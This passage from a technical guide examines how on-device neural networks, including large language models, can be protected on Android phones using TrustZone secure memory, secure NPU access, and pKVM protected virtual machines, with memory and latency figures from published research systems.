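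Chen and He recommended encrypting the sensor link and limiting the number of cancelled tries. Android 17's rules for Classes 2 and 3 require encryption that stops anyone from reading or altering identifiable data outside the isolated environment. Read literally, this requirement would rule out an unencrypted sensor link. Android recommends, but does not require, enforcing the limit on tries inside the TEE.

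A successful attacker also ends up with an image whose features resemble those of the owner's fingerprint. The TEE never releases the template, but the attacker can use enough yes-or-no answers to build a working substitute. Unlimited queries put a protected model at risk in the same way.

### What a language model lacks

Biometric matching works in secure hardware largely because of four conditions:

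- The job is small. The part of the OnePlus's fingerprint image that Chen and He used is 218 by 178 pixels, or about 78 KB at two bytes per pixel. Apple's networks are presumably small as well, given how quickly they run.
- One company controls the sensor, the chip and the software. Apple does, and could install matching keys at both ends of the Touch ID link. The other eight phones in the test combined sensors from three makers with four different TEEs, and none had an encrypted link.
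- Each run is short. Android recommends unlocking the screen within a second of detecting a face or finger. At that rate, a hundred unlocks a day would take less than two minutes in total, so the phone's other features rarely have to wait for the neural processor.
- The output is a yes or no, and the phone limits the number of wrong tries. Each answer reveals very little.

A small network that checks a camera image for one particular object could meet most of these conditions, but a language model with eight billion parameters does not. It needs about 8 GB for its weights and can occupy the processor for many seconds per answer. The user has to be able to read the text it produces, and a limit of five tries would make it useless.

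An outside developer depends on the phone maker and so lacks control over the whole system. A phone maker with its own language model could design the chip and software together, as Apple did for Face ID, but the model would still be large and slow, and it would still output much more than a yes-or-no match.

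## Working out whether a network fits in the secure world

A fingerprint matcher runs in the secure world partly because it is small. For any other network, a developer can use a few multiplications to estimate the memory it needs, then compare that with the memory the device's maker has reserved for the secure world.

### A memory budget

A running network needs memory for four things:

- weights = parameters × bits per weight / 8
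- attention cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens
- activations = the most intermediate results that must exist at the same time
- runtime = the program that runs the network, and the secure operating system under it

The attention cache matters mainly for language models. To choose the next token, a language model uses information about all the earlier ones. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which is why the formula starts with a 2. The model stores these lists so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each list consists of equal parts called heads.

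A keyword spotter, which recognises a few spoken commands, is about the smallest useful network. *Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) used a 49 kB one that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes, such as "yes", "stop" and silence. Its input is a grid of 49 by 43 numbers, and its convolutional layer outputs at most 4,400 more. At one byte per number, the activations need less than 7 kB. The runtime will probably be much larger than the network. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020), an early system for running part of a network in the secure world, set aside 2 MiB for the runtime.

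ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes up 87 MB in the version that Mo and colleagues tested. That version stores each weight as a 32-bit number, so it has about 22 million weights. At 8 bits each, they would need about 22 MB. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the largest layers output about 800,000 numbers each. A layer needs room for its input and its output, and ResNet also keeps an older output for later use, so it needs three buffers. At the largest size and one byte per number, these come to 2.4 MB.

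Wang and colleagues, who designed TZ-LLM, give a more exact size of 7.9 GB for the weights of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, while Wu and colleagues give 7.5 GB for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The difference probably comes from the file format and from how each group counts a gigabyte. A developer who already has the model file should use its actual size.

The model has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and usually stores the cache as 2-byte numbers:

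2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A 512-token prompt therefore needs 64 MiB of cache, and an 8,192-token conversation needs 1 GiB. Wang and colleagues estimate total memory for a 512-token prompt at 8.4 GB, which leaves about 0.4 GB for activations and the runtime.

| | Keyword spotter | ResNet-50, 8-bit | Llama-3-8B, 8-bit, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 49 kB | 22 MB | 7.9 GB |
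| Attention cache | None | None | 0.07 GB |
| Activations | Under 7 kB | 2.4 MB | 0.4 GB, with the runtime |
| Runtime | About 2 MB | About 2 MB | Included above |
| Total | About 2 MB | About 26 MB | 8.4 GB |

Using fewer bits per weight saves the most memory. At 32 bits, ResNet-50 would need about 99 MB in total. Llama-3-8B at 4 bits would still need about 4 GB for its weights alone.

### What real secure worlds reserve

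Published secure-world sizes are tiny by comparison. On its STM32MP15 chips, STMicroelectronics lets a device maker give OP-TEE 640 kB of on-chip secure memory. The HiKey 960, a development board that Mo and colleagues chose because it resembles a phone, has 4 GB of memory. Of that, 16 MiB is secure, about half the 32 MB reserved in OP-TEE's reference set-up. Trusted applications can use 14 MiB of the board's secure memory.

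Product makers may want to reduce the reserve further. Rio, a user of Texas Instruments' support forum, asked on a customer's behalf how to shrink the memory OP-TEE occupies on a board with an AM625 chip. OP-TEE took up 24 MiB out of 512 MB, according to the startup log, and the customer wanted to free some for other tasks.

| Secure memory | Keyword spotter | ResNet-50, 8-bit | Llama-3-8B, 8-bit |
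|---|---|---|---|
| STM32MP15, 640 kB | Only with a very small runtime | No | No |
| HiKey 960, 16 MiB | Yes | No | No |
| AM625 board, 24 MiB | Yes | Just too large | No |
| OP-TEE reference set-up, 32 MB | Yes | Yes, if little else runs there | No |

The image classifier is borderline. At 4 bits per weight, its weights would take about 11 MB, so it might fit in the HiKey's 14 MiB if it stayed accurate enough at that precision. A language model is far too large for the secure world on any of these devices. TinyLlama-1.1B, the smallest that Wang and colleagues tested, needs 1 GB for its 8-bit weights, about 30 times OP-TEE's entire reference reserve.

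These are development boards and embedded chips. A phone may well reserve more, for instance to decrypt protected video, so a developer has to ask the phone's maker. The developer should also ask how much of the reserved memory a single trusted application can use. In Mo and colleagues' tests, the secure operating system gave the application 11,408 KiB when it started, regardless of how many network layers were inside it.

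### How early systems made networks fit

Offline Model Guard protected the whole keyword spotter, though not in the secure world. It relied on SANCTUARY, a design that temporarily takes one processor core from Android and starts a small separate system on it in the normal world. The TrustZone address space controller then reserves a block of memory for that core alone. On a HiKey 960 with 3 GB of memory, the protected spotter took 387 ms to process 100 one-second recordings, and the unprotected one took 379 ms. Both were 75% accurate.

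A slowdown of about 2% is encouraging, but the network was so small that we can't infer much from it about larger ones. Bayerl and colleagues argued that their design had no built-in memory limit and could run Google's 80 MB dictation model, but they didn't test this. They also had to use a development board, because most manufacturers restrict developers' access to TrustZone.

DarkneTZ handles networks that don't fit by putting only the last layers in the secure world. The normal world runs the earlier layers and passes their output through shared memory to a trusted application, which decrypts the remaining layers and finishes the computation.

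Mo and colleagues tested six image classifiers of 4 to 159 MB with only the last layer in the secure world, and processor time rose by less than 2%. For two smaller networks, the same protection added about 3%. Protecting as many layers as would fit added about 10% during training, but it made a single classification take up to ten times as much processor time. Most of that extra time went on starting the trusted application and allocating its memory, which an app would need to do only once if it kept the trusted application loaded.

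DarkneTZ's main purpose was to stop membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular picture was in a network's training data. Hiding the last layer made the attack no better than random guessing. Hiding only that layer is a much weaker defence against theft, because all the other layers are in Android's memory. Mo and colleagues point out that the early layers of a network learn general features that transfer well to new tasks. A thief who had those layers could probably train a new last layer for a small fraction of the original cost.

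Another way to fit a network is to load it in pieces. Huang and colleagues describe T-Slices, a system that cuts layers into slices small enough for secure memory, loads them in turn and keeps the rest encrypted in ordinary memory. All the weights stay protected, but the secure world has to decrypt them again on every run. This suits a classifier that runs once per photo, but a language model like Llama-3-8B uses all its weights for every token, so they would have to be decrypted each time. Even at the speed Wang and colleagues measured, 0.9 s to decrypt 8 GB, the model could generate only about one token per second.

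Later systems split a network between the secure world and a fast untrusted processor, and many disguise the weights that the untrusted processor handles. In *Game of Arrows* (August 2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues broke several of these disguises by comparing the disguised weights with those of public models, and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy.

### Why the reserve is hard to enlarge

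The size of the reserve is set in the device's firmware. On the STM32MP15, the device maker sets it with an OP-TEE build option and a matching entry in the file that describes the hardware. STMicroelectronics' example also locks the hardware setting that keeps the normal world out. An app developer can't change any of this, but a phone maker can enlarge the reserve by permanently taking memory from the rest of the phone.

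Reserving enough secure memory for a large language model would leave a phone severely short of memory for other uses. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory had 8.83 GB in use just after startup. That leaves about 7.2 GB, less than the 8.4 GB that Llama-3-8B needs. Android fills spare memory with apps and data that the user may want again. It could free some of that memory, but those apps would then open more slowly. On a NanoPC-T6 development board with 16 GB, holding 8 GB as secure memory cut the throughput of a PostgreSQL database from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. This 43% drop is only a rough guide to the effect on phones, because a database is not a typical phone app.

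The alternative is to borrow the memory when the user asks a question and return it afterwards. This is slow because each of TrustZone's few secure regions has to be one unbroken block. Microchip, a maker of chips with an address space controller, explains that software defines a region only by its base and top addresses, so the region can't skip a page that an app is using. 8 GiB of memory contains about 2.1 million 4 KiB pages, so eight regions can't cover free pages scattered among them.

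Linux can clear an unbroken block with its Contiguous Memory Allocator (CMA). At startup, CMA sets aside a range of physical memory that apps may use only for pages the kernel can move. When the secure world requests the range, the kernel empties it by copying each occupied page to a free page elsewhere, updating the app's memory map and releasing the old page. Someone still has to choose the size of the range in advance. The log that Rio posted shows a 128 MiB range, which is enough for a 32-bit ResNet-50 but not for any of the language models above.

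Wu and colleagues found that allocating 8 GB on the NanoPC-T6 while other programs occupied another 8 GB took 6.44 s through Linux's contiguous memory allocator (CMA) and 0.56 s through an ordinary request, which accepts scattered pages. The CMA delay grows with the amount of memory in use. CMA was also fast with no background load, but phones rarely have that little memory in use.

If the secure world returns its memory after each answer, the next answer faces the same delay. With Llama 3.1 8B and a 128-token prompt, Wu and colleagues found that this increased the time to first token, the delay between a prompt and the first word of the answer, by a factor of about 2.5. A developer therefore has to choose between slowing down the phone's other apps and slowing down the model, unless they change how the secure world gets its memory. TZ-LLM hides much of the delay by loading later layers while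 earlier ones run, and FlexServe uses a hypervisor to protect scattered pages of memory.

### A language model without these remedies

Both groups also measured the simple approach, in which the secure world borrows the memory, loads the model and runs it on the main processor. Wang and colleagues ran an 8-bit Llama-3-8B with a 512-token prompt on an Orange Pi 5 Plus board with 16 GB of memory.

| Step | Time |
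|---|---|
| Start the software and read the model's description and vocabulary | 2.3 s |
| Obtain 8 GB of unbroken memory | Up to 4.2 s |
| Load the encrypted weights from storage | About 4.2 s |
| Decrypt them | 0.9 s |
| Process the prompt on the main processor | 164 s |

The first four steps add 11.6 s. Protecting the model accounts for only about 5 s of that, which is spent obtaining the memory and decrypting the weights. An unprotected model would also have to start up and load from storage if it wasn't already in memory.

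Processing the prompt takes far longer than any other step. On existing phones, the secure world has no NPU because makers assign the NPU to the normal world at startup. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on the NanoPC-T6 with an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B and a 128-token prompt. The computation took 30.06 s on the main processor in the secure world and 1.94 s on the NPU in the normal world.

The two processor timings are roughly consistent, at 0.32 s per token on the Orange Pi and 0.23 s on the NanoPC. Both come from development boards. A new flagship phone would probably have a faster processor and a faster NPU, so users would still notice a large difference between a protected and an unprotected model.

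The NPU matters much less once the model starts answering. Wang and colleagues found that it made prompt processing 12.5 times faster for Llama-3-8B but generating later tokens only 1.3 times faster, because the model generates them one at a time and can't keep the NPU busy. Running a protected model without an NPU therefore causes the least slowdown with short prompts, such as a single question, and the most with long ones, such as a message thread to be summarised.

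Solving the memory problem alone would cut only a few seconds from a wait of almost three minutes. If the secure world had an NPU, the 164 s would fall to about 13 s, and the 11.6 s of start-up would be nearly half of the total.

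## Giving the secure world a graphics or neural processor

An NPU would remove most of the wait when a protected language model answers a long prompt, and TrustZone hardware can let the secure world use one. But phone makers still usually assign NPUs and other accelerators to Android.

### Why Android usually keeps the accelerator

Wang and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for the Rockchip NPU on their test board and the parts of Linux it depends on total over 60,000 lines of code. The secure operating system they used has 17,000, so moving the driver there would more than quadruple the amount of code that has to be correct.

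Giving the secure world a graphics processor (GPU), which can also run neural networks, is no easier. The runtime library for Arm's Mali GPUs alone is 48 MB, according to *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021). The library compiles GPU programs on the phone and relies on a full operating system. Much GPU software is also proprietary, and researchers have found vulnerabilities in it.

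Android also needs the accelerator for its own features, such as object detection and photo editing. Android and the secure world could each have a complete driver and take turns, but every handover would require reinitialising a driver, which takes 32 ms on the Rockchip NPU. If a camera app used the NPU ten times a second while a protected model was generating a response, each use would need a handover in both directions, and the twenty handovers would take 640 ms of every second.

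The most serious problem is direct memory access. Once an accelerator can reach secure memory, an attacker who controls it can make it copy the weights into ordinary memory. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that phone NPUs typically have access to secure memory that holds facial features, so a malicious NPU job could steal those too. Secrets can also remain in the accelerator's own local memory. LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that affected platforms from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, let attackers recover model data from there.

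### Four ways to share or surrender it

The simplest solution is to give the accelerator to the secure world permanently. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this at startup, after which the normal world can't access the accelerator. That might suit a single-purpose camera. On a phone, Android would lose the GPU it uses for games and much of its interface.

SecDeep ran seven image networks 16 to 172 times faster than the main processor did without acceleration. This baseline makes the speedup look larger because it didn't use the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. An unprotected main processor that used them was about as fast as SecDeep's GPU, and an unprotected GPU was 3 to 5 times faster. Liu and colleagues also had to simulate secure access to the GPU because its driver isn't fully open source.

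More importantly for a model's owner, SecDeep protects the user's data but does not keep the weights secret. It loads them outside the secure world and only checks that nobody has changed them.

*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves the GPU driver in the normal world and lets both worlds use the GPU. (The system is unrelated to Android's StrongBox key storage.) The driver prepares each protected job, then calls a small program at EL3. That program locks the GPU's control registers using a stage-2 page table, the memory map that a hypervisor normally uses to limit which memory an operating system can reach. It then checks that no other job is running, verifies the GPU's own memory map, decrypts the data and starts the job.

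This needed 1,366 lines of trusted code, compared with about 30,000 for the GPU driver alone. It slowed six general computing benchmarks by 4.7% to 15.3%. The main difficulty is passing data from one job to the next. A benchmark with 4,094 jobs took 37 minutes when everything was encrypted between jobs, 52 s when the data was left decrypted but locked, and 49 s without protection. A neural network also consists of many jobs in a row, so it would face the same problem.

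In the neural network tests, Deng and colleagues encrypted the inputs and outputs but only checked the weights for tampering. The slowdown was 2.8% for the smallest network and 19.7% for the largest. Their system can decrypt any data, so it could presumably hide weights too, but the tests didn't measure the overhead of doing so. It also permanently reserves 264 MB of memory, which is far too little for a large language model. Wang and colleagues add that the software that runs the network stays in the normal world, where an attacker could alter it.

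Another approach doesn't need the driver once the model is in use. *Safe and Practical GPU Computation in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2023) builds on a method from *GPUReplay* (2021). A typical network sends the GPU the same sequence of commands whatever the input, so software can record the commands once, using the full driver, and replay them in the secure world on new inputs. The replayer is about 30 KB.

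A recording works only on the exact GPU model it was made on, and phones use about 80 models. Park and Lin therefore run the driver on a cloud server that has no GPU. The phone's secure world connects the driver to the phone's own GPU over the internet and never sends the weights or the user's data. Recording even a small network that recognises handwritten digits took about 2,800 exchanges with the GPU and 117 s over a mobile connection. Grouping the exchanges and predicting the GPU's replies reduced recording to between 10 and 40 s for the networks tested. Replaying was 25% faster than running the network normally because the phone did not have to run the driver.

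This method requires the model's owner to trust the cloud service. The phone also needs a connection for the first run, and its other apps can't use the GPU during recording. The secure world must have enough memory for the whole neural network, so this method alone doesn't make a language model fit.

Feng and colleagues changed the NPU hardware. Their design checks memory access in larger pieces than usual, matching the way neural networks read data. It also separates secure from ordinary data inside the NPU, so protected and unprotected networks can run at the same time. The driver stays untrusted, and a small monitor in the secure world makes the essential checks. In a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, the protection caused no measurable slowdown and added less than 1% to the hardware. This is probably the cleanest solution, but it can't be added to existing phones through a software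 update.

| Design | What the model's owner must trust | What the phone loses | Are the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecDeep, by Liu and colleagues | About 1,000 lines by its own count; Deng and colleagues also count the GPU driver | The GPU, permanently | No |
| StrongBox, by Deng and colleagues | 1,366 lines, at the most privileged level | 264 MB, and the GPU during protected jobs | Not in the neural network tests |
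| GPU replay, by Park and Lin | A 30 KB replayer and a cloud service | The GPU during recording and replay | Yes |
| sNPU, by Feng and colleagues | A small monitor and a redesigned NPU | Almost nothing, but it needs a new chip | Yes |

All four also rely on the chip's existing security hardware and the software that sets it up.

### Loading the model while it runs

The largest network that Liu and colleagues tested was 138 MB. TZ-LLM has to handle 7.9 GB on existing hardware, so it must obtain memory as well as an NPU. It solves the memory problem with what Wang and colleagues call pipelined restoration. A network uses its weights in a known order, so the first layer can start running while the rest of the model is still in storage.

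Each group of weights goes through five steps:

1. The secure operating system has Linux clear a block of memory directly after the previous one. It checks that the address Linux returns really is next to the memory it already has.
2. The normal world's file system loads the encrypted weights straight into that block. An attacker can still read the block at this point, but would see only encrypted data.
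3. The secure operating system extends the protected region to cover the block.
4. The trusted application that runs the model decrypts the weights. A checksum reveals whether the normal world supplied the wrong data.
5. The main processor and the NPU compute the part of the network that uses these weights.

While one layer is in step 5, later layers go through steps 1 to 4. Step 3 has to come before step 4, or an attacker could read the decrypted weights.

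Based on the earlier timings for Llama-3-8B, running these steps one after another would take about 22 s, even with an NPU. If they overlapped perfectly, the total would be close to the 13 s that the NPU takes to process the prompt.

Perfect overlap isn't possible, because the main processor has to clear the memory, decrypt the weights and do some of the network's calculations, such as attention. TZ-LLM gives priority to any calculation that is ready to run. When none is ready, it prepares the weights the network will need soonest. It also divides clearing and decrypting into small pieces, so it can interrupt them as soon as a calculation is ready. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, the delay was at most 10.4% above the theoretical minimum for any schedule.

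After an answer, TZ-LLM returns memory to the normal world only as other apps need it, starting with the last layers. This order keeps the protected memory in one unbroken block, as TrustZone requires, and retains the weights that the next answer will need first. A second protected region holds the attention cache and other temporary data. Starting the software takes 2.3 s, most of which TZ-LLM avoids by saving an encrypted copy of the software's initial state and restoring it each time.

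### One NPU with two drivers

TZ-LLM splits the NPU driver's work to avoid moving the whole driver into the secure world. The full driver stays in the normal world, where it decides which job runs next and controls the NPU's power and clock speed. In the secure world, a second driver of about 1,000 lines prepares and launches the protected jobs.

1. The trusted application creates a job. The secure driver keeps the job's commands and data in secure memory, gives it a number and puts an empty stand-in into the normal driver's queue.
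2. When the stand-in reaches the front of the queue, the normal driver calls the secure driver.
3. The secure driver switches the NPU to secure mode.
4. It checks that it prepared this job, that the job hasn't already run and that its number is the next in order.
5. It launches the job and waits for the NPU to signal that it has finished.
6. It switches the NPU back. The normal driver discards the stand-in and starts the next job.

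An attacker who controls the kernel also controls the job queue. Without the checks in step 4, the attacker could run a job before it was ready, repeat or reorder jobs, and perhaps corrupt the computation in a way that exposes the weights.

Step 3 consists of three operations, and their order is just as important.

| Operation | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| Block the normal world from the NPU's control registers and send the NPU's signals to the secure world | If this came after the wait, an attacker could start a new job just after the driver had found the NPU idle |
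| Wait for any normal-world job to finish | If this came after the NPU gained access to secure memory, a job already running could copy the weights out |
| Give the NPU access to secure memory | By now, only the secure driver can start a job |

The secure driver runs with the privileges of an ordinary trusted application. It can reach the NPU's control registers but not those of other secure devices, and the NPU can reach only the memory set aside for its jobs. A bug in the driver therefore shouldn't expose fingerprints or payment keys. The secure operating system needed only 112 new lines of code.

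These figures understate the amount of trusted code, because the trusted application also contains llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, and parts of OpenSSL, a large encryption library. A serious flaw in either could expose the weights, however short the NPU driver is.

Wang and colleagues also trust the NPU hardware, and their handover steps don't include clearing its internal memory. After LeftoverLocals, a phone maker would need to check that the next job can't read anything the protected model left there. Software in the normal world can also see how much memory each part of the model uses and how long its jobs take, which may reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

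### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models, from TinyLlama-1.1B (1 GB) to Llama-3-8B (7.9 GB), on their Orange Pi board. The prompts came from three collections: ordinary conversations, chats to summarise and tasks in which a model operates a phone's apps. To make conditions difficult, they filled 6 to 13 GB of the board's 16 GB of memory with other software.

| Compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
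|---|---|---|
| The simple protected version, without an NPU or overlapping | 76.1–90.9% lower | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model that also loads from storage | 5.2–28.3% higher | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% higher for summaries and app tasks; an overhead of 2.5× to 3.7× for conversations | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The second row is the best measure of the delay added by protection itself, since both models overlap loading with computing. Some cases were worse than these averages. With a 128-token prompt, the extra delay was 22.2% to 55.3%, compared with at most 22.3% for 32 tokens and 15.2% for 512. TZ-LLM has time to clear memory and decrypt while it reads from storage if the prompt is short, or while the NPU is busy if the prompt is long. With a medium prompt, neither period is long enough.

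Users may care more about the third row. If a phone maker would otherwise keep its assistant in memory all day, protecting it would make short questions noticeably slower, with an overhead of 8.5× in the worst test. Wang and colleagues consider an always-loaded model impractical because of the memory it occupies. Their argument is convincing for Llama-3-8B, but less so for a 1 GB model on a phone with 16 GB of memory. TZ-LLM can also keep some or all of a model in secure memory, which reduces the delay but gives up the memory savings.

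Other apps slow down only slightly. When an object detector or image classifier used the NPU at the same time as the language model, sharing the NPU between the secure and normal worlds slowed these apps by at most 3.8% more than sharing it within the normal world. Clearing memory lowered scores on Geekbench, a general speed test, by up to 6.7%, but only while the model was processing a prompt.

TZ-LLM is a poor fit for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Which ones it uses depends on the text, so TZ-LLM can't predict them and loads every expert. Later answers may use the extra experts if they are still in memory. But for a single short question, the phone would free memory for weights it never uses, then load and decrypt them, losing much of the speed that makes these models attractive.

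### NPUs that the secure world can already use

TZ-LLM is a research prototype that runs on one Rockchip chip with OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system. It needs changes to both the normal kernel and the secure operating system, which an app developer can't make on a customer's phone. Wang and colleagues examined the public Linux driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could split it in the same way, but they didn't build that version.

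Some phones already let isolated software use an NPU. On iPhones, for example, the Neural Engine has a secure mode for Face ID, but outside developers can't run their own models in it.

Feng and colleagues describe two other arrangements in commercial phones. In one, the phone maker adds a bit to the NPU's memory management unit that marks the whole NPU as secure or non-secure. The secure operating system then needs the full driver, and the phone must clear the NPU's sensitive data every time it switches between the two modes. In the other, the maker reserves one NPU core for secure tasks and leaves another to ordinary apps. This avoids the switching, but the reserved core is idle when no secure task is running.

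Feng and colleagues don't name the makers, so their account is good evidence that such phones exist but doesn't help a developer choose one. For Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Google chips, a developer should treat secure NPU access as unconfirmed until the chip maker documents it for the exact model. Even a documented secure mode may not be enough, because the phone maker also has to supply a driver in the secure operating system, allow the developer's trusted application to use it and provide enough secure memory for the model.

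## Isolating the model with a hypervisor instead of TrustZone alone

TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks of memory, so a phone has to free a large block before it can run a language model in the secure world. A hypervisor can protect memory one page at a time, wherever the free pages are. Google has built such a hypervisor into Android, and two research groups have used the same mechanism to protect a model's weights from a compromised kernel.

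### Protecting memory page by page

Apps don't use physical memory addresses. Each app has its own virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps a page table that translates them, typically in pages of 4 KiB. When a hypervisor runs at EL2, the kernel's table gives only an intermediate address. A stage-2 page table, which the hypervisor controls, turns that into a physical one:

virtual address → intermediate address → physical address

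The hypervisor hides a page by deleting its entry from Android's stage-2 table. An attacker with root can still edit the kernel's own table, but no address in it will lead to the hidden page. The hypervisor can hide any page, so a model's pages can be scattered across memory.

Stage-2 tables restrict only the processor cores. An NPU fetches data directly, and its requests pass through the SMMU (system memory management unit, or IOMMU in many papers), which has its own page tables. If the hypervisor left the SMMU under Android's control, an attacker could copy the weights out through a device such as the NPU.

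### Android's protected virtual machines

Android's hypervisor, pKVM, extends KVM, the hypervisor in Linux. It can run a protected virtual machine, a small separate operating system whose memory Android can't read. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security*, pKVM tracks the owner of every physical page, and only the owner can share it. pKVM wipes a virtual machine's pages before returning them to Android. Android still decides when the virtual machine runs, so an attacker who controls Android could deny it processor time but couldn't read its memory. Leaving scheduling to Android also keeps pKVM small, at roughly 10,000 lines of code.

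In *Android Virtualization Framework*, Constantinescu and Brazdil (2022) write that Google didn't simply use TrustZone because it was too privileged and too fragmented. A flaw in secure-world software can endanger the whole phone, whereas Android and a protected virtual machine can't read each other's memory.

That benefits the phone's owner more than the model's owner. The secure world can read all normal-world memory, including a protected virtual machine's, so the model's owner has to trust both the hypervisor and the secure world. A break like the one on the Redmi phone would expose a model whether it ran in the secure world or in a protected virtual machine.

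The start-up checks prevent Android from substituting its own software. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* describes them:

1. The phone's bootloader verifies the virtual machine firmware and loads it into memory that pKVM then protects.
2. When Android starts a protected virtual machine, pKVM makes this firmware the first code to run inside it. Android can't skip this step.
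3. The firmware checks the virtual hardware that Android has set up and verifies the guest kernel's signature. If any check fails, it stops.
4. The firmware derives secrets for the virtual machine and starts the kernel.

The secrets come from a chain that begins with a value unique to the device. At each stage, in simplified form:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of the next stage's code, salt)

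KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. Altered software has a different hash, so it gets a different secret and can't decrypt what the original software stored. A legitimate update also changes the hash, so Android has a storage service called Secretkeeper. Google says it gives a virtual machine's secrets only to the original or an authorised upgrade, so an attacker can't read them by going back to a vulnerable version.

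Attestation takes two steps. Google's server first checks a special virtual machine on the phone. That machine then checks the certificates of the virtual machine being attested and issues it a certificate that chains back to Google. A server could use this attestation to release a model's key only to particular isolated software, which ordinary key attestation can't guarantee.

Most app developers can't use protected virtual machines directly, because only images signed by Google or the device maker will start, and only apps signed with the phone's platform key can request permission to create one. Unlocking the bootloader invalidates each virtual machine's private data. The owner of an unlocked phone can replace pKVM, so a model's server should refuse such phones.

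### A certified hypervisor, but for whose secrets?

Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announced that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security evaluation standard for connected devices. The laboratory Dekra evaluated pKVM using the highest grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing under the Common Criteria standard, which covers resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. Google says that many TEEs have no formal certification or only a lower one, and that it will require phone makers to use isolation of the same standard for some security operations.

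The certificate is good evidence about pKVM, but it doesn't cover a model's own software inside the virtual machine or an NPU driver. Some phones use a different hypervisor. According to a Qualcomm article co-written by Heragu, the company's software centre replaced pKVM with its own hypervisor, Gunyah.

Google mostly presents these virtual machines as protection for users' data. In *Android's Agentic Future*, it names pKVM among the technologies that protect the data behind assistance features such as Magic Cue. In October 2026, Ang and Jiang introduced AISeal in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. AISeal isolates AI tasks that handle personal data in a protected virtual machine, and Google designed it to keep that data private even if an attacker takes over all of Android.

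Google hasn't guaranteed that a protected virtual machine will hide a model from the phone's owner, so developers can't rely on it for that. Constantinescu and Brazdil did list machine learning and intellectual property among the uses that need this kind of isolation. A later talk by a Google engineer, *A Linux VM on Android via AVF* (Cha, 2025), gave biometrics, key management and copy protection as examples. No shipped product is publicly confirmed to use a protected virtual machine to hide a model from the owner. One may exist, since a company needn't advertise it, and a model that runs inside AISeal might be hidden as a side effect.

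### Giving a virtual machine the NPU

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a protected virtual machine to hide a neural network and run it on the NPU. In their conference talk, Moon and colleagues described the attackers as malicious device owners. ASGARD extends pKVM on a Rockchip chip running Android 13, without changing the NPU's proprietary software or the EL3 monitor.

The model's maker signs the virtual machine's image and sends the model only after attestation. The virtual machine encrypts its copy before it shuts down, so it doesn't need to download the model again. To use the NPU:

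1. The virtual machine requests the NPU from the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor makes the NPU's control registers reachable only from that virtual machine.
3. It sets the SMMUs so that the NPU can reach the virtual machine's memory and no other device can.
4. The virtual machine runs the network with its own unmodified copy of the NPU driver.
5. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes this access and resets the NPU to clear its registers.

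Moon and colleagues also disabled the NPU's optional internal memory, in case weights stayed there after a reset. Each handover took less than 0.04 ms, far less than reinitialising a driver would take. Android starts the NPU once and keeps control of its power and clock, so the driver in the virtual machine never has to do either.

The design adds about 2,200 lines of code to a 12,000-line hypervisor. Far more code runs in the virtual machine, which contains a Linux kernel and the proprietary NPU software. Moon and colleagues cut the virtual machine's image from 28 MB to 17.4 MB by removing unused features, but they cite only 1.5 MB for the secure operating system on an old Pixel. A serious flaw in the remaining code could still expose the weights.

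With MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, protection added 2.01% to the total time, including the NPU handovers. Other models initially slowed down more because their NPU jobs were often interrupted. When an NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it signals the main processor to take over. The signal goes to Android first, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine and re-enter it. With these extra switches, the slowdown reached 33.88% for one small language model.

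Moon and colleagues reduced these interruptions by reordering the network so that unsupported operations run together where possible. This cut the exits in one object detector from 13 to two. Across six models, the final overhead ranged from −1.36% to 6.07%. The unprotected version probably lacked the reordering, so the negative figure reflects a speedup from reordering rather than from isolation.

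Because Android controls interrupts, a compromised kernel could also send a false signal that the NPU had finished, making the virtual machine continue with incomplete results. In theory, this could push raw weights towards the output. Moon and colleagues think stealing the whole model this way would be difficult in a deep network, and suggest that the hypervisor could check each signal.

The tests ran small networks in a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory. They show that a protected virtual machine can use an NPU with little overhead, but not how it would get enough memory for a language model on a phone running other apps.

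### Memory that Android can manage but not read

FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, addresses the memory problem. It runs the language model as a trusted application in the secure world, but stores the weights and attention cache in normal-world memory called Flex-Mem. A hypervisor hides Flex-Mem from Android, but the secure world can still read it.

The trusted application requests memory from a small monitor that runs partly at EL2 and partly at EL3. The monitor has Android allocate whatever pages are free, removes them from Android's stage-2 table and the SMMU's tables, and passes them to the secure operating system. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 s, about eleven times faster than clearing a contiguous block.

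Android can also request memory back when other apps need it. The trusted application chooses which pages to give up. It can erase weights because an encrypted copy is in storage, but it has to encrypt and save the attention cache before erasing it. Android's request returns before this work has finished. If an app then tries to use a page that isn't ready, the monitor makes the app wait. With these optimisations, returning 128 MB took 2.89 ms instead of 74.69 ms.

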